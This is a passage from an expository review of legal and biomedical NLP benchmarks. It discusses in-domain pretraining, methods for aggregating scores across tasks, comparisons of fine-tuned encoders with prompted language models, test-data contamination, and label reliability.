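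The sheer amount of specialised text seems to matter less than one might expect. In a small course project, Sanchez and Zhang (2022), in *The Effects of In-Domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT*, pretrained BERT from scratch on 4, 8 and 12 GB of biomedical articles and tested it on three BLURB tasks:

| Task | General BERT | 4 GB | 8 GB | 12 GB | PubMedBERT (21 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of diseases (NCBI-disease) | 84.3 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
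| Hallmarks of cancer (HoC) | 79.0 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Questions (PubMedQA) | 54.4 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 55.8 |

Pretraining on the first 4 GB raised the average score 2.0 points above general BERT's, compared with 2.7 points for PubMedBERT. On disease names, the model reached 87.0 after a single pass through the 4 GB. Sanchez and Zhang put the cost of about two days of pretraining at $1,072. Gu and colleagues also found that more text did not always improve results. When they added full articles to PubMedBERT's abstracts, making the corpus five times as large, its BLURB score fell slightly, from 81.2 to 81.0. It rose to 81.5 only after they also trained for 60% longer.

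The best predictor of the gains is how closely the pretraining text resembles the task. Pretraining on court decisions helps with CaseHOLD but not with consumer contracts. PrivacyGLUE scores improve with pretraining on privacy policies but not on legal text, and training BioBERT further on clinical notes makes it worse at research papers. The model may be learning facts and concepts of the field, or only which words often occur together in such documents. Benchmark scores cannot separate the two, because either would help a classifier that has few labelled examples. Cloze tests, in which a model fills in a missing legal term, measure its knowledge more directly.

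## Combining task scores into one ranking

Legal-BERT ranks first on LexGLUE because it has the highest average over the seven tasks, although another encoder has the best macro-F1 on four of them. Any ranking that combines scores from several tasks needs a rule for how much a gain on one task offsets a loss on another.

### Three kinds of mean

For n tasks with scores x₁ to xₙ, the usual candidates are:

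arithmetic mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)

Suppose model A scores 90 on one task and 50 on another, while model B scores 69 on both. A has the higher arithmetic mean (70 to 69), but B has the higher geometric mean (69 to 67.1) and harmonic mean (69 to 64.3).

The arithmetic mean gives a point the same weight on every task. The geometric mean gives equal percentage gains the same weight, so going from 50 to 55 counts as much as going from 80 to 88. The harmonic mean gives even more weight to gains on low-scoring tasks. For example, Legal-BERT has a macro-F1 of 57.4 on EUR-LEX and 83.0 on LEDGAR. One more point on EUR-LEX would raise its geometric mean about 1.4 times as much as one more point on LEDGAR, and its harmonic mean about 2.1 times as much. The geometric and harmonic means therefore favour models with balanced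 scores, but they also give extra weight to any task with low scores, even if the scores are low only because the labels are unreliable.

Multiplying all scores on one task by a constant does not change a ranking based on the geometric mean. This helps when tasks have different units, but F1 always runs from 0 to 100. A drawback is that the ranking depends on whether one measures success or error. On UNFAIR-ToS, for example, Legal-BERT's micro-F1 is 0.4% higher than BERT's in relative terms (96.0 against 95.6), but its shortfall from 100 is 9% smaller. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way.

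### Re-ranking GLUE and SuperGLUE

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated four general leaderboards with the geometric and harmonic means because they consider the arithmetic mean unsuitable for tasks that differ so much in difficulty and size. With either alternative, the human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. The order did not change on XTREME and XGLUE, two multilingual benchmarks where the models' scores were further apart. They concluded that no model had yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

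On SuperGLUE, however, the new mean did not cause the change. The official average covers eight tasks, while Shavrina and Malykh also included two diagnostic datasets in their geometric and harmonic means. On one of these, people score 76.6 and the leading model, a version of DeBERTa, scores 66.7. Calculating every mean over both sets of tasks separates the two changes:

| Tasks | Mean | Humans | DeBERTa |
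|---|---|---|---|
| 8 scored tasks | arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| 8 scored tasks | geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| 8 scored tasks | harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| 8 tasks and 2 diagnostic sets | arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| 8 tasks and 2 diagnostic sets | geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| 8 tasks and 2 diagnostic sets | harmonic | 88.0 | 86.9 |

Whichever mean is used, DeBERTa leads on the eight tasks and humans lead on all ten. The choice of mean probably didn't change the leader on GLUE either. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied the geometric mean to a later version of the GLUE leaderboard and got the same top seven as with the arithmetic mean. The human baseline was outside the top seven both times.

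### LexGLUE with three means and with five tasks

Chalkidis and colleagues report all three means, following Shavrina and Malykh. They acknowledge the criticism that averages combine tasks that differ in amount of training data, complexity and metric, but reply that using F1 throughout and taking the harmonic mean reduce the problem. Using a common metric is an improvement on GLUE, which mixes accuracy, F1 and correlations. But macro-F1 over nine types of clause still measures something different from macro-F1 over 100 topics of EU law.

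The harmonic mean makes almost no difference, as the macro-F1 averages show:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Arithmetic, without SCOTUS and CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | 72.0 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 72.4 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | 70.9 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Longformer | 70.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| DeBERTa | 69.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| BigBird | 69.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| BERT | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
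| RoBERTa | 68.7 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 69.5 |

BigBird is another general encoder for long documents. The three means give the same order, except that DeBERTa and BigBird tie on the harmonic mean. All seven models have their lowest score on EUR-LEX, and those scores are within 1.3 points of each other, so giving low scores extra weight lowers every model's mean by about the same amount.

Removing tasks changes the ranking more. The last column leaves out the two tasks based on US case law, as someone who works only with European law and contracts might. CaseLaw-BERT then loses second place, as described earlier, and plain BERT rises from sixth to third. BERT is only 0.1 points behind Longformer, so its exact place means little, but the ranking no longer shows both legal models ahead of all the general ones.

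Legal-BERT ranks first whichever two of the seven tasks are left out. Of the 21 possible pairs, CaseLaw-BERT ranks second for 17 and Longformer for the other four.

When tasks are weighted equally, those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. The best and worst encoders are 8.2 points apart on SCOTUS but only 1.3 apart on EUR-LEX and on LEDGAR, so SCOTUS can move a model much further up or down. EUR-LEX and LEDGAR have by far the most documents in the benchmark, yet removing both changes only the order of DeBERTa, BigBird and BERT, which are within about 0.2 points of each other.

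Larger leaderboards can be much less stable at the top. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE. Six different models came first on at least one set, and there were almost 60 different top threes. On LexGLUE, Legal-BERT has the highest average on all 35 possible sets of four tasks, which is good evidence that its first place does not depend on the choice among these seven tasks. However, LexGLUE's greater stability may partly reflect its size, because close rivals are less likely among seven models than among 55.

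### BLURB's average over task types

BLURB averages the scores within each of six types of task and then averages the six results. Gu and colleagues thought that a plain average over the 13 datasets would give too much weight to simpler tasks such as named entity recognition, which have many datasets.

This reduces the weight of the five name-finding datasets, which share a sixth of the BLURB score and so count for one thirtieth each. But it gives a sixth to BIOSSES, the only sentence-similarity dataset, whose test set has just 20 sentence pairs. A change of 3 points on BIOSSES moves the BLURB score by 0.5 points, while the same change on a name-finding dataset with thousands of disease names moves it by 0.1. The BIOSSES score is also a correlation, which may not have the same spread as an F1 score or an accuracy.

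The choice can affect the size of a lead without changing the order. From the results of Yasunaga and colleagues, both averages can be calculated for three models:

| Model | Average over 6 task types | Average over 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| BioLinkBERT-base | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| BioLinkBERT-large | 84.3 | 84.8 |

A plain average reduces the base model's lead over PubMedBERT from 2.3 to 1.9 points. It would affect PubMedBERT's much smaller lead over BioBERT more, since more than half of that lead comes from BIOSSES.

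All seven encoders in LexGLUE would keep their places if its four areas (human rights, US law, EU law and contracts) counted equally, or if the two ECtHR tasks, which use the same cases, counted as one.

### Average rank

Another way to limit the influence of SCOTUS is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks. Dehghani and colleagues list this among the alternatives to the mean score. The next table applies it to LexGLUE's macro-F1 scores, with tied models sharing the average of their places, and adds two voting rules:

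| Model | Mean score | Mean rank | Tasks in first place | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | 72.0 | 1.9 | 3 | +6 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | 70.9 | 3.6 | 1 | +3 |
| Longformer | 70.6 | 3.0 | 1 | +3 |
| DeBERTa | 69.7 | 3.9 | 1 | 0 |
| BigBird | 69.6 | 5.1 | 0 | −4 |
| BERT | 69.5 | 4.9 | 0 | −4 |
| RoBERTa | 68.7 | 5.5 | 1 | −4 |

Longformer overtakes CaseLaw-BERT on mean rank because it rarely ranks low, whereas CaseLaw-BERT is last on EUR-LEX and second to last on ECtHR B.

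Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, points out that ranking sets every gap between neighbours to 1. On EUR-LEX, RoBERTa gets rank 1 and CaseLaw-BERT rank 7 for a difference of 1.3 points, some of which may be due to the seeds. As a remedy, Dehghani and colleagues mention sorting scores into buckets one point wide and giving all models in a bucket the same rank. Five of the seven models would then tie for first on EUR-LEX. But two models with scores of 57.0 and 56.9 would still fall into different buckets.

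Another fault of mean rank is that adding a third model can change the order of two others, even though their own scores stay the same. Longformer and CaseLaw-BERT each beat the other on three LexGLUE tasks and tie on LEDGAR, so they are level when only those two are ranked. Adding the word-count SVM puts CaseLaw-BERT ahead, because the SVM beats Longformer on SCOTUS but never beats CaseLaw-BERT. Adding DeBERTa instead puts Longformer ahead, because DeBERTa beats CaseLaw-BERT on three tasks and Longformer on two.

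### Voting rules and pairwise wins

The last two columns of the table use rules from voting theory, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Rofin and colleagues tested eight such rules on benchmarks. Plurality counts only first places, so RoBERTa's 0.2-point lead on EUR-LEX ties it with CaseLaw-BERT and Longformer even though it has the lowest mean score. The Borda rule gives a model one point for every model it beats on each task, which is equivalent to ranking by mean rank. Copeland's rule compares models in pairs, and the model that scores higher on more tasks wins. A model's Copeland score is its wins minus its losses.

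Legal-BERT beats each of the other six encoders in this way, which makes it a Condorcet winner. This supports its first place without assuming that a point on one task is worth a point on another. The result of each pairwise comparison also stays the same when other models join or leave the leaderboard, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) emphasises. A model's average win rate against the others can change when this happens.

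However, pairwise contests do not always produce a ranking. On LexGLUE, RoBERTa beats BERT by four tasks to three, BERT beats BigBird by three to two with two ties, and BigBird beats RoBERTa by four to two with one tie. This cycle is known in voting theory as a Condorcet paradox, and the three models tie under Copeland's rule.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard and added others one at a time until there were 30. The order changed about 8 times per run with Borda and 3 times with Copeland, averaged over 50 runs. It never changes when systems are ranked by mean score. Plurality and the Minimax rule, which ranks a system by its heaviest pairwise defeat, left most of the 30 systems tied with others.

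These rules can also change which entry ranks first. On GLUE, the human baseline's average is well down the list, but it ranks second under plurality because it has the best scores on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, it ranks first under both plurality and Copeland.

*ArrowFlow* (2026) summarises Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet three conditions together. If every task ranks model A above model B, the combined ranking must do so too. The order of A and B must depend only on how the tasks order those two. No single task may determine the result. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases where rankings have enough structure to avoid this conflict. For example, rankings are "single-peaked" if the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. In tests with three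 metrics on the subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, this held for all subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings.

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that start from rankings, but benchmarks have scores. The arithmetic mean meets all three conditions, but only by assuming that points on different tasks are interchangeable. Readers who know how much a point on each task matters to them should use their own weights. Others may find the separate task scores more useful. KILT, a benchmark of tasks that require knowledge from Wikipedia, reports no overall score.

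The choice of task weights can change which system ranks first. Rofin and colleagues found that ten of the 22 systems on the SuperGLUE leaderboard could become a Condorcet winner under some set of weights. They also ranked seven models on accuracy, computational efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average accuracy, but small, fast models moved to the top in a plain Borda count because it included four efficiency measures for every GLUE task. These measures gave efficiency more weight in the ranking, just as BLURB's many name-finding datasets give more weight to name-finding.

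### Gains on four of seven tasks

Researchers sometimes report the number of tasks on which they beat earlier results instead of an aggregate score. In October 2026, Siddig and Georges reported in *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models* that they had improved on the published LexGLUE baselines on four of the seven tasks. They had further trained existing encoders on the German road traffic regulations, using three exercises: recognising which sentence comes next, matching a passage to its place in a graph of the regulations, and judging whether an answer to a traffic question is correct. They conclude that the models learned legal reasoning that carries over to other areas of law.

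The best results on the four tasks come from three different models:

| Task and measure | Starting model of the best new version | New score | Best published base-size encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A, micro-F1 | BERT-ECHR | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| ECtHR A, macro-F1 | BERT-EurLex | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| ECtHR B, micro-F1 | BERT-ECHR | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| ECtHR B, macro-F1 | BERT-ECHR | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| UNFAIR-ToS, micro-F1 | CaseLaw-BERT | 96.8 | 96.0 |
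| UNFAIR-ToS, macro-F1 | CaseLaw-BERT | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| CaseHOLD | CaseLaw-BERT | 77.0 | 75.4 |

BERT-ECHR and BERT-EurLex are BERT models pretrained on human-rights cases and EU law. The gain on ECtHR B appears only in micro-F1. On ECtHR A, the larger RoBERTa in LexGLUE's appendix had already scored higher on both measures (73.8 and 67.6).

On macro-F1, the three models average 68.6, 68.3 and 66.9 over the seven tasks, all below the 68.7 of RoBERTa, the weakest of LexGLUE's seven encoders. This is mainly because of EUR-LEX, where they score 43.5 to 46.6 and the published encoders score 56.6 to 57.9. Taking the best of the three scores on each task gives an average of only 70.6. The models look better on micro-F1, averaging 78.1 to 78.6. The best of them would rank third, just ahead of Longformer and behind the two legal models. Siddig and Georges note that performance fell on SCOTUS, EUR-LEX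 and LEDGAR.

Entering three models also gives three chances to win each task. If the three new encoders and LexGLUE's seven were all equally good and the tasks were independent, a new encoder would lead by luck on about two of the seven tasks on average, and on four or more about 13% of the time. Counting a lead on either micro-F1 or macro-F1 as a success makes leading on four tasks even more likely. Selecting the winner also inflates its score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that, among closely matched models, halving this inflation requires about four times as many test problems.

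A test of the traffic-law training would compare each model before and after it. Siddig and Georges do this for questions about traffic law, but on LexGLUE they give no results for BERT-ECHR or BERT-EurLex without the new training. The closest comparison is with the CaseLaw-BERT results in the LexGLUE paper. After the traffic-law training, CaseLaw-BERT's macro-F1 is 3.7 points higher than in that paper on UNFAIR-ToS, 1.6 higher on CaseHOLD and 0.3 higher on ECtHR B. It is lower on the other four tasks, including by 17.8 points on SCOTUS and 13.1 on EUR-LEX. These drops could come from the traffic-law training or from differences in how the two teams fine-tuned the model.

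The paper lists a single seed, 42, and gives no spread for the LexGLUE scores. If each score comes from one run, the comparison slightly favours the published baselines, which are the best of five runs by development score. But single runs on UNFAIR-ToS can easily differ by 3 points of macro-F1, so the gain there may not be repeatable. The gain on CaseHOLD is more promising because that test set has 3,900 questions. Fine-tuning CaseLaw-BERT with and without the training on German traffic law, using the same code and several seeds, would show whether that training helps with US court decisions.

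## Comparing fine-tuned encoders with prompted general models

All the encoders ranked so far learned each task from the same labelled examples, whereas a prompted model usually gets only an instruction, a list of labels and perhaps a few examples. A table that lists both kinds of model therefore compares ways of learning a task as well as the models themselves.

### What the labelled examples teach

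An encoder's score depends heavily on the size of its training set. When Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation*, trained the hierarchical version of Legal-BERT on only 100 cases from ECtHR A, its micro-F1 was 27.9. In LexGLUE, where it was trained on 9,000 cases, its micro-F1 was 70.0.

The encoder also learns the annotators' conventions from those cases. Several of the 100 topics in EUR-LEX might fit a given law, and the 55,000 training examples show which ones the EU's indexers tend to choose. A prompted model given only the topic names has to guess which ones they would choose.

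In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on unfair contract terms, using an altered version of UNFAIR-ToS with three policy sections instead of eight types of clause. Given a written policy, Gemini scored a macro-F1 of 74.9. A second model then studied the errors on a few hundred labelled examples and wrote short rules for the prompt, listing exceptions before violations. With no change to Gemini itself, macro-F1 rose to 86.0 on 350 test items. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from missing information about which clauses the annotators counted as violations. The 86.0 can't be compared with Legal-BERT's 83.0, because the tasks differ.

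### ChatGPT on LexGLUE in 2023

Prompted models started far behind. Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, tested the first ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on 1,000 test cases from each LexGLUE task, at a total cost of $26. Where the texts were short enough, a second test added eight labelled examples to the prompt. The table gives micro-F1 before macro-F1:

| Task | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, eight examples | Legal-BERT, fine-tuned |
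|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 55.3 / 50.6 | not tested | 70.0 / 64.0 |
| ECtHR B | 62.8 / 55.3 | not tested | 80.4 / 74.7 |
| SCOTUS | 43.8 / 42.0 | not tested | 76.4 / 66.5 |
| EUR-LEX | 32.5 / 21.1 | 24.8 / 13.2 | 72.1 / 57.4 |
| LEDGAR | 70.1 / 56.7 | 62.1 / 51.1 | 88.2 / 83.0 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 41.4 / 22.2 | 64.7 / 32.5 | 96.0 / 83.0 |
| CaseHOLD | 59.3 | not tested | 75.3 |

The paper reports average micro-F1 scores of 49.0 for ChatGPT and 78.9 for Legal-BERT. These are harmonic means; the arithmetic means are 52.2 and 79.8. On SCOTUS, ChatGPT was at a further disadvantage because it could process only about 4,000 tokens, half as many as the hierarchical encoders.

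ChatGPT's result on UNFAIR-ToS is worse than it looks, because a program that always answers "nothing unfair" has a micro-F1 of about 89 under LexGLUE's scoring, more than twice ChatGPT's. The paper instead compares ChatGPT with random guessing, which scores below 3 on this task, evidently because the guesses never include "None".

The prompt may have contributed to the poor result. It described the sentence as "unfair with respect to some of the following options" and then listed "None" as the last option. A model that took this wording literally would flag far too many sentences. The eight examples may have reduced this problem by showing that "None" is a common answer.

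On EUR-LEX and LEDGAR, the examples lowered micro-F1 by about 8 points. Chalkidis suggests that eight examples can cover most of a set of nine labels but only a few of 100, and may bias the model towards the labels they include.

### Prompts and examples

Chalkidis also tried three prompts on ECtHR B. A clearer question raised micro-F1 from 62.8 to 64.0 and macro-F1 from 55.3 to 58.2. Adding a description to each article number, such as "Right to life", did not improve the scores further.

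Other changes to a prompt affect scores much more. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine small or older models on CaseHOLD and on ContractNLI, where a model judges whether a contract supports a given statement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy on ContractNLI from 57.0% to 65.5% but lowered it on CaseHOLD from 53.7% to 37.7%. The effect also depended on the model. In one set of CaseHOLD runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37, so a different prompt could easily reverse their order.

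Adding examples to the prompt usually helps, but not always. In *IntLawNER* (2026), a benchmark for finding names and other entities in international law texts, five examples raised every model's micro-F1 by 0.5 to 14.8 points. The paper suggests that the examples showed the models where an entity should begin and end, rather than making up for a lack of ability. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), where models classify how later court decisions treat a precedent, examples lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 67.7% to 57.6%. Outside law, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) found that labelled examples alone worked better than label names alone for every model and dataset tested.

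### Turning answers into labels

An encoder can only predict labels that are on the list. A prompted model writes text, and a program has to convert that text into labels. Researchers do this in several ways:

- Chalkidis looked for the correct label's name in the answer. If there was no exact match, the program chose the label closest in meaning, so even an irrelevant answer received a label.
- Vaddi's program took the first valid label when an answer contained several, and counted answers without one as wrong.
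- Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for a fixed closing line. If it was missing, they used the last conclusion in the text, because a model may suggest one answer and then revise it.
- Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, required the models to return only the letter of an option, in a format that the software enforced.

Vaddi's rule could explain part of the drop on CaseHOLD. If a model discusses option A before settling on C, the program may record A. Vaddi also limited the step-by-step answers to 512 tokens, so some may have ended before reaching a conclusion. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes models worse at identifying holdings.

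Even recent models sometimes produce labels that are not among the options. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did this in 0.12% to 0.9% of test cases. That is too rare to affect most comparisons, but it would still be a nuisance in a database that accepts only fixed labels.

### Different tests under the same name

Each text processed by a prompted model costs money, so researchers often test these models on a sample. Vaddi drew 500 cases at a time from CaseHOLD and 225 from ECtHR A, where he or she took at most nine for each combination of violated articles. This limit gives rare combinations more weight than they have in the full test set and probably makes the sample harder.

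Vaddi then compares the best prompted result on ECtHR A, an accuracy of 11.9%, with macro-F1 scores above 60 for fine-tuned encoders. But this accuracy counts a case as correct only if the model predicts exactly the right set of articles. A model that predicts two of three violated articles and no wrong ones gets no credit for the case, although its F1 would be 80%.

The opposite problem arises when researchers simplify the task. Sadhu and colleagues asked models whether one named article had been violated. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the cases it answered, but this isn't directly comparable with Legal-BERT's macro-F1 of 64.0 on ECtHR A, where the model has to choose among ten articles without knowing which ones the applicant invoked. Sadhu and colleagues' sample also had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time, and the 88.9% appears to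 be 24 of 27 answers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) likewise tests GPT-5.4 only on Article 10 (freedom of expression).

Sometimes the two kinds of model get different tasks within one study. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses the first 800 test laws from EUR-LEX. Its prompted methods choose from a shortlist of 32 topics per law, while the trained models choose from all 100. The shortlist removes many wrong answers, but if it omits a correct topic, the prompted model can't choose it.

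### Exposure to test data

LexGLUE's texts and labels are public, so a general model may have been pretrained on both. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

CaseHOLD is the best-studied example. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to replace the case names and citations in each passage with invented ones, so that a model could not simply recognise the case. Demir extended this test by giving a model only the citation. Accuracy was still 74.4%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge to solve the task.

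Lawyers are expected to know famous cases, so this kind of memory is not necessarily a flaw. Exposure is a more serious problem on ECtHR A, where the model should predict a ruling from the facts. The published judgment contains both, so a model that has memorised it can recall the ruling instead of predicting it.

A chronological split no longer ensures that test cases are newer than a prompted model's training data. LexGLUE's newest human-rights cases date from 2019, long before current general models such as GPT-5.2 finished training. This may favour the prompted model even if it has memorised none of these cases, because it could have learned from later legal texts.

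### Results from 2026

By 2026, prompted models were ahead on some legal tasks and behind on others. For the two human-rights tasks, Wizwand's *Legal Classification on ECtHR A* (2026) and *Legal classification on ECtHR B* (2026), which are pages that collect published scores, list these results from the study by Zhang and colleagues in May:

| Model | ECtHR A, micro-F1 / macro-F1 | ECtHR B, micro-F1 / macro-F1 |
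|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 79.3 / 76.3 | 74.0 / 73.0 |
| Legal-BERT | 76.3 / 65.6 | 82.0 / 78.4 |

Legal-BERT leads GPT-5.2 by 8 points of micro-F1 at predicting which articles applicants allege were violated, but GPT-5.2 leads at predicting which violations the court finds (ECtHR A). Legal-BERT's scores are higher in this comparison than in LexGLUE, by about 6 points of micro-F1 on ECtHR A, so the setup must differ. GPT-5.2's scores should therefore not be compared with those published in LexGLUE.

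GPT-5.2 also does better on rulings than on allegations, although rulings should be harder to predict. ChatGPT in 2023 and Legal-BERT both do better on allegations. GPT-5.2's result may be due to memorising some of the judgments, or to applicants often adding weak complaints to their main one. An encoder can learn this second pattern from 9,000 cases, while a prompted model may list only the articles with strong support in the facts. Testing GPT-5.2 on judgments issued after its training data ends would help to separate the two explanations.

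On EUR-LEX, where the indexers' conventions matter most, GPT-5.2 has a macro-F1 of 40.4 without examples. That is almost twice ChatGPT's score in 2023, but well below the 57.4 that LexGLUE reports for Legal-BERT. Zhang and colleagues reached 49.1 with a third method, which finds the most similar training documents and uses their labels. It needs no fine-tuning but still benefits from the indexers' earlier choices.

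In September, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, compared models on 718 passages from 42 tax opinions about corporate reorganisations. The task is to decide which of five functions a passage has, such as stating a rule or applying it to the facts. The scores are macro-F1:

| Model | Passage only | With the whole opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75 | 79 |
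| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 70 | 76 |
| Legal-BERT | 71 | not tested |
| Word counts | 69 | not tested |
| ModernBERT | 65 | not tested |

GPT-5-mini beats Legal-BERT by 5 points when given the whole opinion but trails it by 1 point when both get only the passage. Brena and colleagues left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the encoders' outputs, so fine-tuning might have raised the encoders' scores. They describe the GPT results as points of comparison rather than strict baselines.

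GPT-5.4 scores higher than Legal-BERT even when given only the passage, without context. But when Brena and colleagues merge the conclusion and analysis categories, both models score 80. GPT-5.4's advantage on the passage alone therefore seems to come mostly from distinguishing a court's final conclusion from the reasoning that leads to it.

Prompted models have the clearest lead on CaseHOLD. In October, Demir reported an accuracy of 88.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 5,314 questions. The best encoder discussed so far, Stammbach's large ModernBERT with further pretraining on court opinions, scores 78.6 on a different selection of questions. Sampling error can't explain a gap of almost 10 points. The gap may understate what general models can do, because Demir used inexpensive models at low reasoning settings. CaseHOLD also suits prompting, since the prompt includes the five candidate answers and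 there are few labelling conventions to learn.

### What a lead can mean

If a fine-tuned encoder outscores a prompted model, it has reproduced the annotators' labels more closely after training on labelled examples. That is a good reason for a publisher with thousands of labelled documents and a fixed list of topics to use it. The higher score does not show that the encoder has more legal knowledge, because the prompted model may be assigning different labels that a lawyer would also accept.

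A prompted general model may outscore a fine-tuned encoder because it has better legal knowledge, uses more context or has memorised the test data. The general model might improve further if it were fine-tuned on the same examples, so its lead does not show that fine-tuning is useless.

An overall gap between two models can also hide the fact that each is better on different parts of a benchmark. On IntLawNER, GPT-5.5 prompted without examples and Legal-BERT are almost level on micro-F1, at 82.7 and 82.0, but GPT-5.5 leads on macro-F1 by 75.0 to 62.7. Nearly all of that lead comes from two of the seven entity types, where Legal-BERT scores only 7.8 and 33.8. Both types are evidently rare, so Legal-BERT probably had too few examples of them to learn from. On two other types, Legal-BERT beats GPT-5.5 by about 5 points.

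A more informative comparison would give both models the same documents and vary the number of labelled examples from none to several thousand. It would show how many examples an encoder needs to match the prompted model, which would help an organisation decide whether to pay for labelling.

### LegalBench

LegalBench, which Guha, Nyarko and colleagues released in 2023, is designed for prompted models. Legal professionals helped develop its 162 tasks, many of which are much narrower than LexGLUE's. Most tasks come with only a handful of labelled examples, intended for the prompt rather than for fine-tuning. The unfair_tos task described earlier is part of LegalBench. It allows only one answer per clause, so answers are easier to parse than in LexGLUE's multi-label version.

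This design makes the comparison fairer to prompted models, but it leaves encoders with too little data for ordinary fine-tuning. Results also still depend on the prompt. Vaddi points out that the original LegalBench study tested 20 models with a single prompting approach, so a model that responds better to another approach may rank too low.

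## Whether the scores track competence in the field

Legal-BERT achieved a micro-F1 of 80.4 on 1,000 past cases in ECtHR B. Taking this score as evidence of competence in human-rights law relies on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models and distinguishes several kinds, including content validity, which means that the tasks cover all important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity, which means that the score predicts later performance.

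For a domain benchmark, the step from score to competence depends on four assumptions:

- The labels are right, or at least ones that experts would accept.
- The model bases its answers on features of the text that matter in the field.
- The tasks represent the work of the field.
- Good results on the test set carry over to real use.

### Human baselines and label quality

GLUE and SuperGLUE include human scores, but LexGLUE and PrivacyGLUE do not. In the PrivacyGLUE paper, Shankar and colleagues explain that privacy experts are hard to find and expensive. Chalkidis and colleagues also mention the cost in the LexGLUE paper, and suggest that several legal experts could relabel part of the data, which would provide a human score and show how often experts agree. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 32.4% included a comparison to human performance.

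Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether Legal-BERT's macro-F1 of 57.4 on EUR-LEX is poor or close to the best possible. A human score would also need careful interpretation. A lawyer new to the EuroVoc thesaurus might score lower than Legal-BERT because of unfamiliarity with the indexers' habits, which have little to do with understanding EU law.

The standard for a correct label also depends on the task. On ECtHR A, the court's ruling is the right answer by definition, even if many lawyers think the court decided badly. The LexGLUE paper describes all its labels as by-products of official procedures, but the UNFAIR-ToS labels are legal opinions of researchers who read the contracts. Others may not share those opinions, so relabelling UNFAIR-ToS would be especially useful.

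The best evidence on how often legally trained readers agree comes from privacy policies. For *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels* (Marotta-Wurgler and Stein, 2025), two law students independently answered 64 multiple-choice questions about each of 149 companies' policies. The students agreed 79% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.55. Most of the disagreement came from seven questions, and the students agreed more often when they felt more confident.

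Disagreement of this size limits what a score can mean. Suppose every question had two possible answers, one of them right, and each student independently chose it with probability a. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79

This gives a ≈ 0.88, so a model that was always right would match one student's labels only 88% of the time. A model could score higher only by learning to reproduce the student's mistakes.

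Marotta-Wurgler and Stein think some questions have no single right answer, because policies are often ambiguous and courts have to settle what they mean. They therefore spent ten weeks trying to separate real ambiguity from avoidable confusion. At weekly meetings, they traced each disagreement to the wording of the question, the available answers, a legal rule that applies when a policy is silent, a student's mistake or the policy itself. They kept the disagreements that came from the policy and fixed the other problems where they could. Most dataset builders instead treat disagreement as an error to correct or remove.

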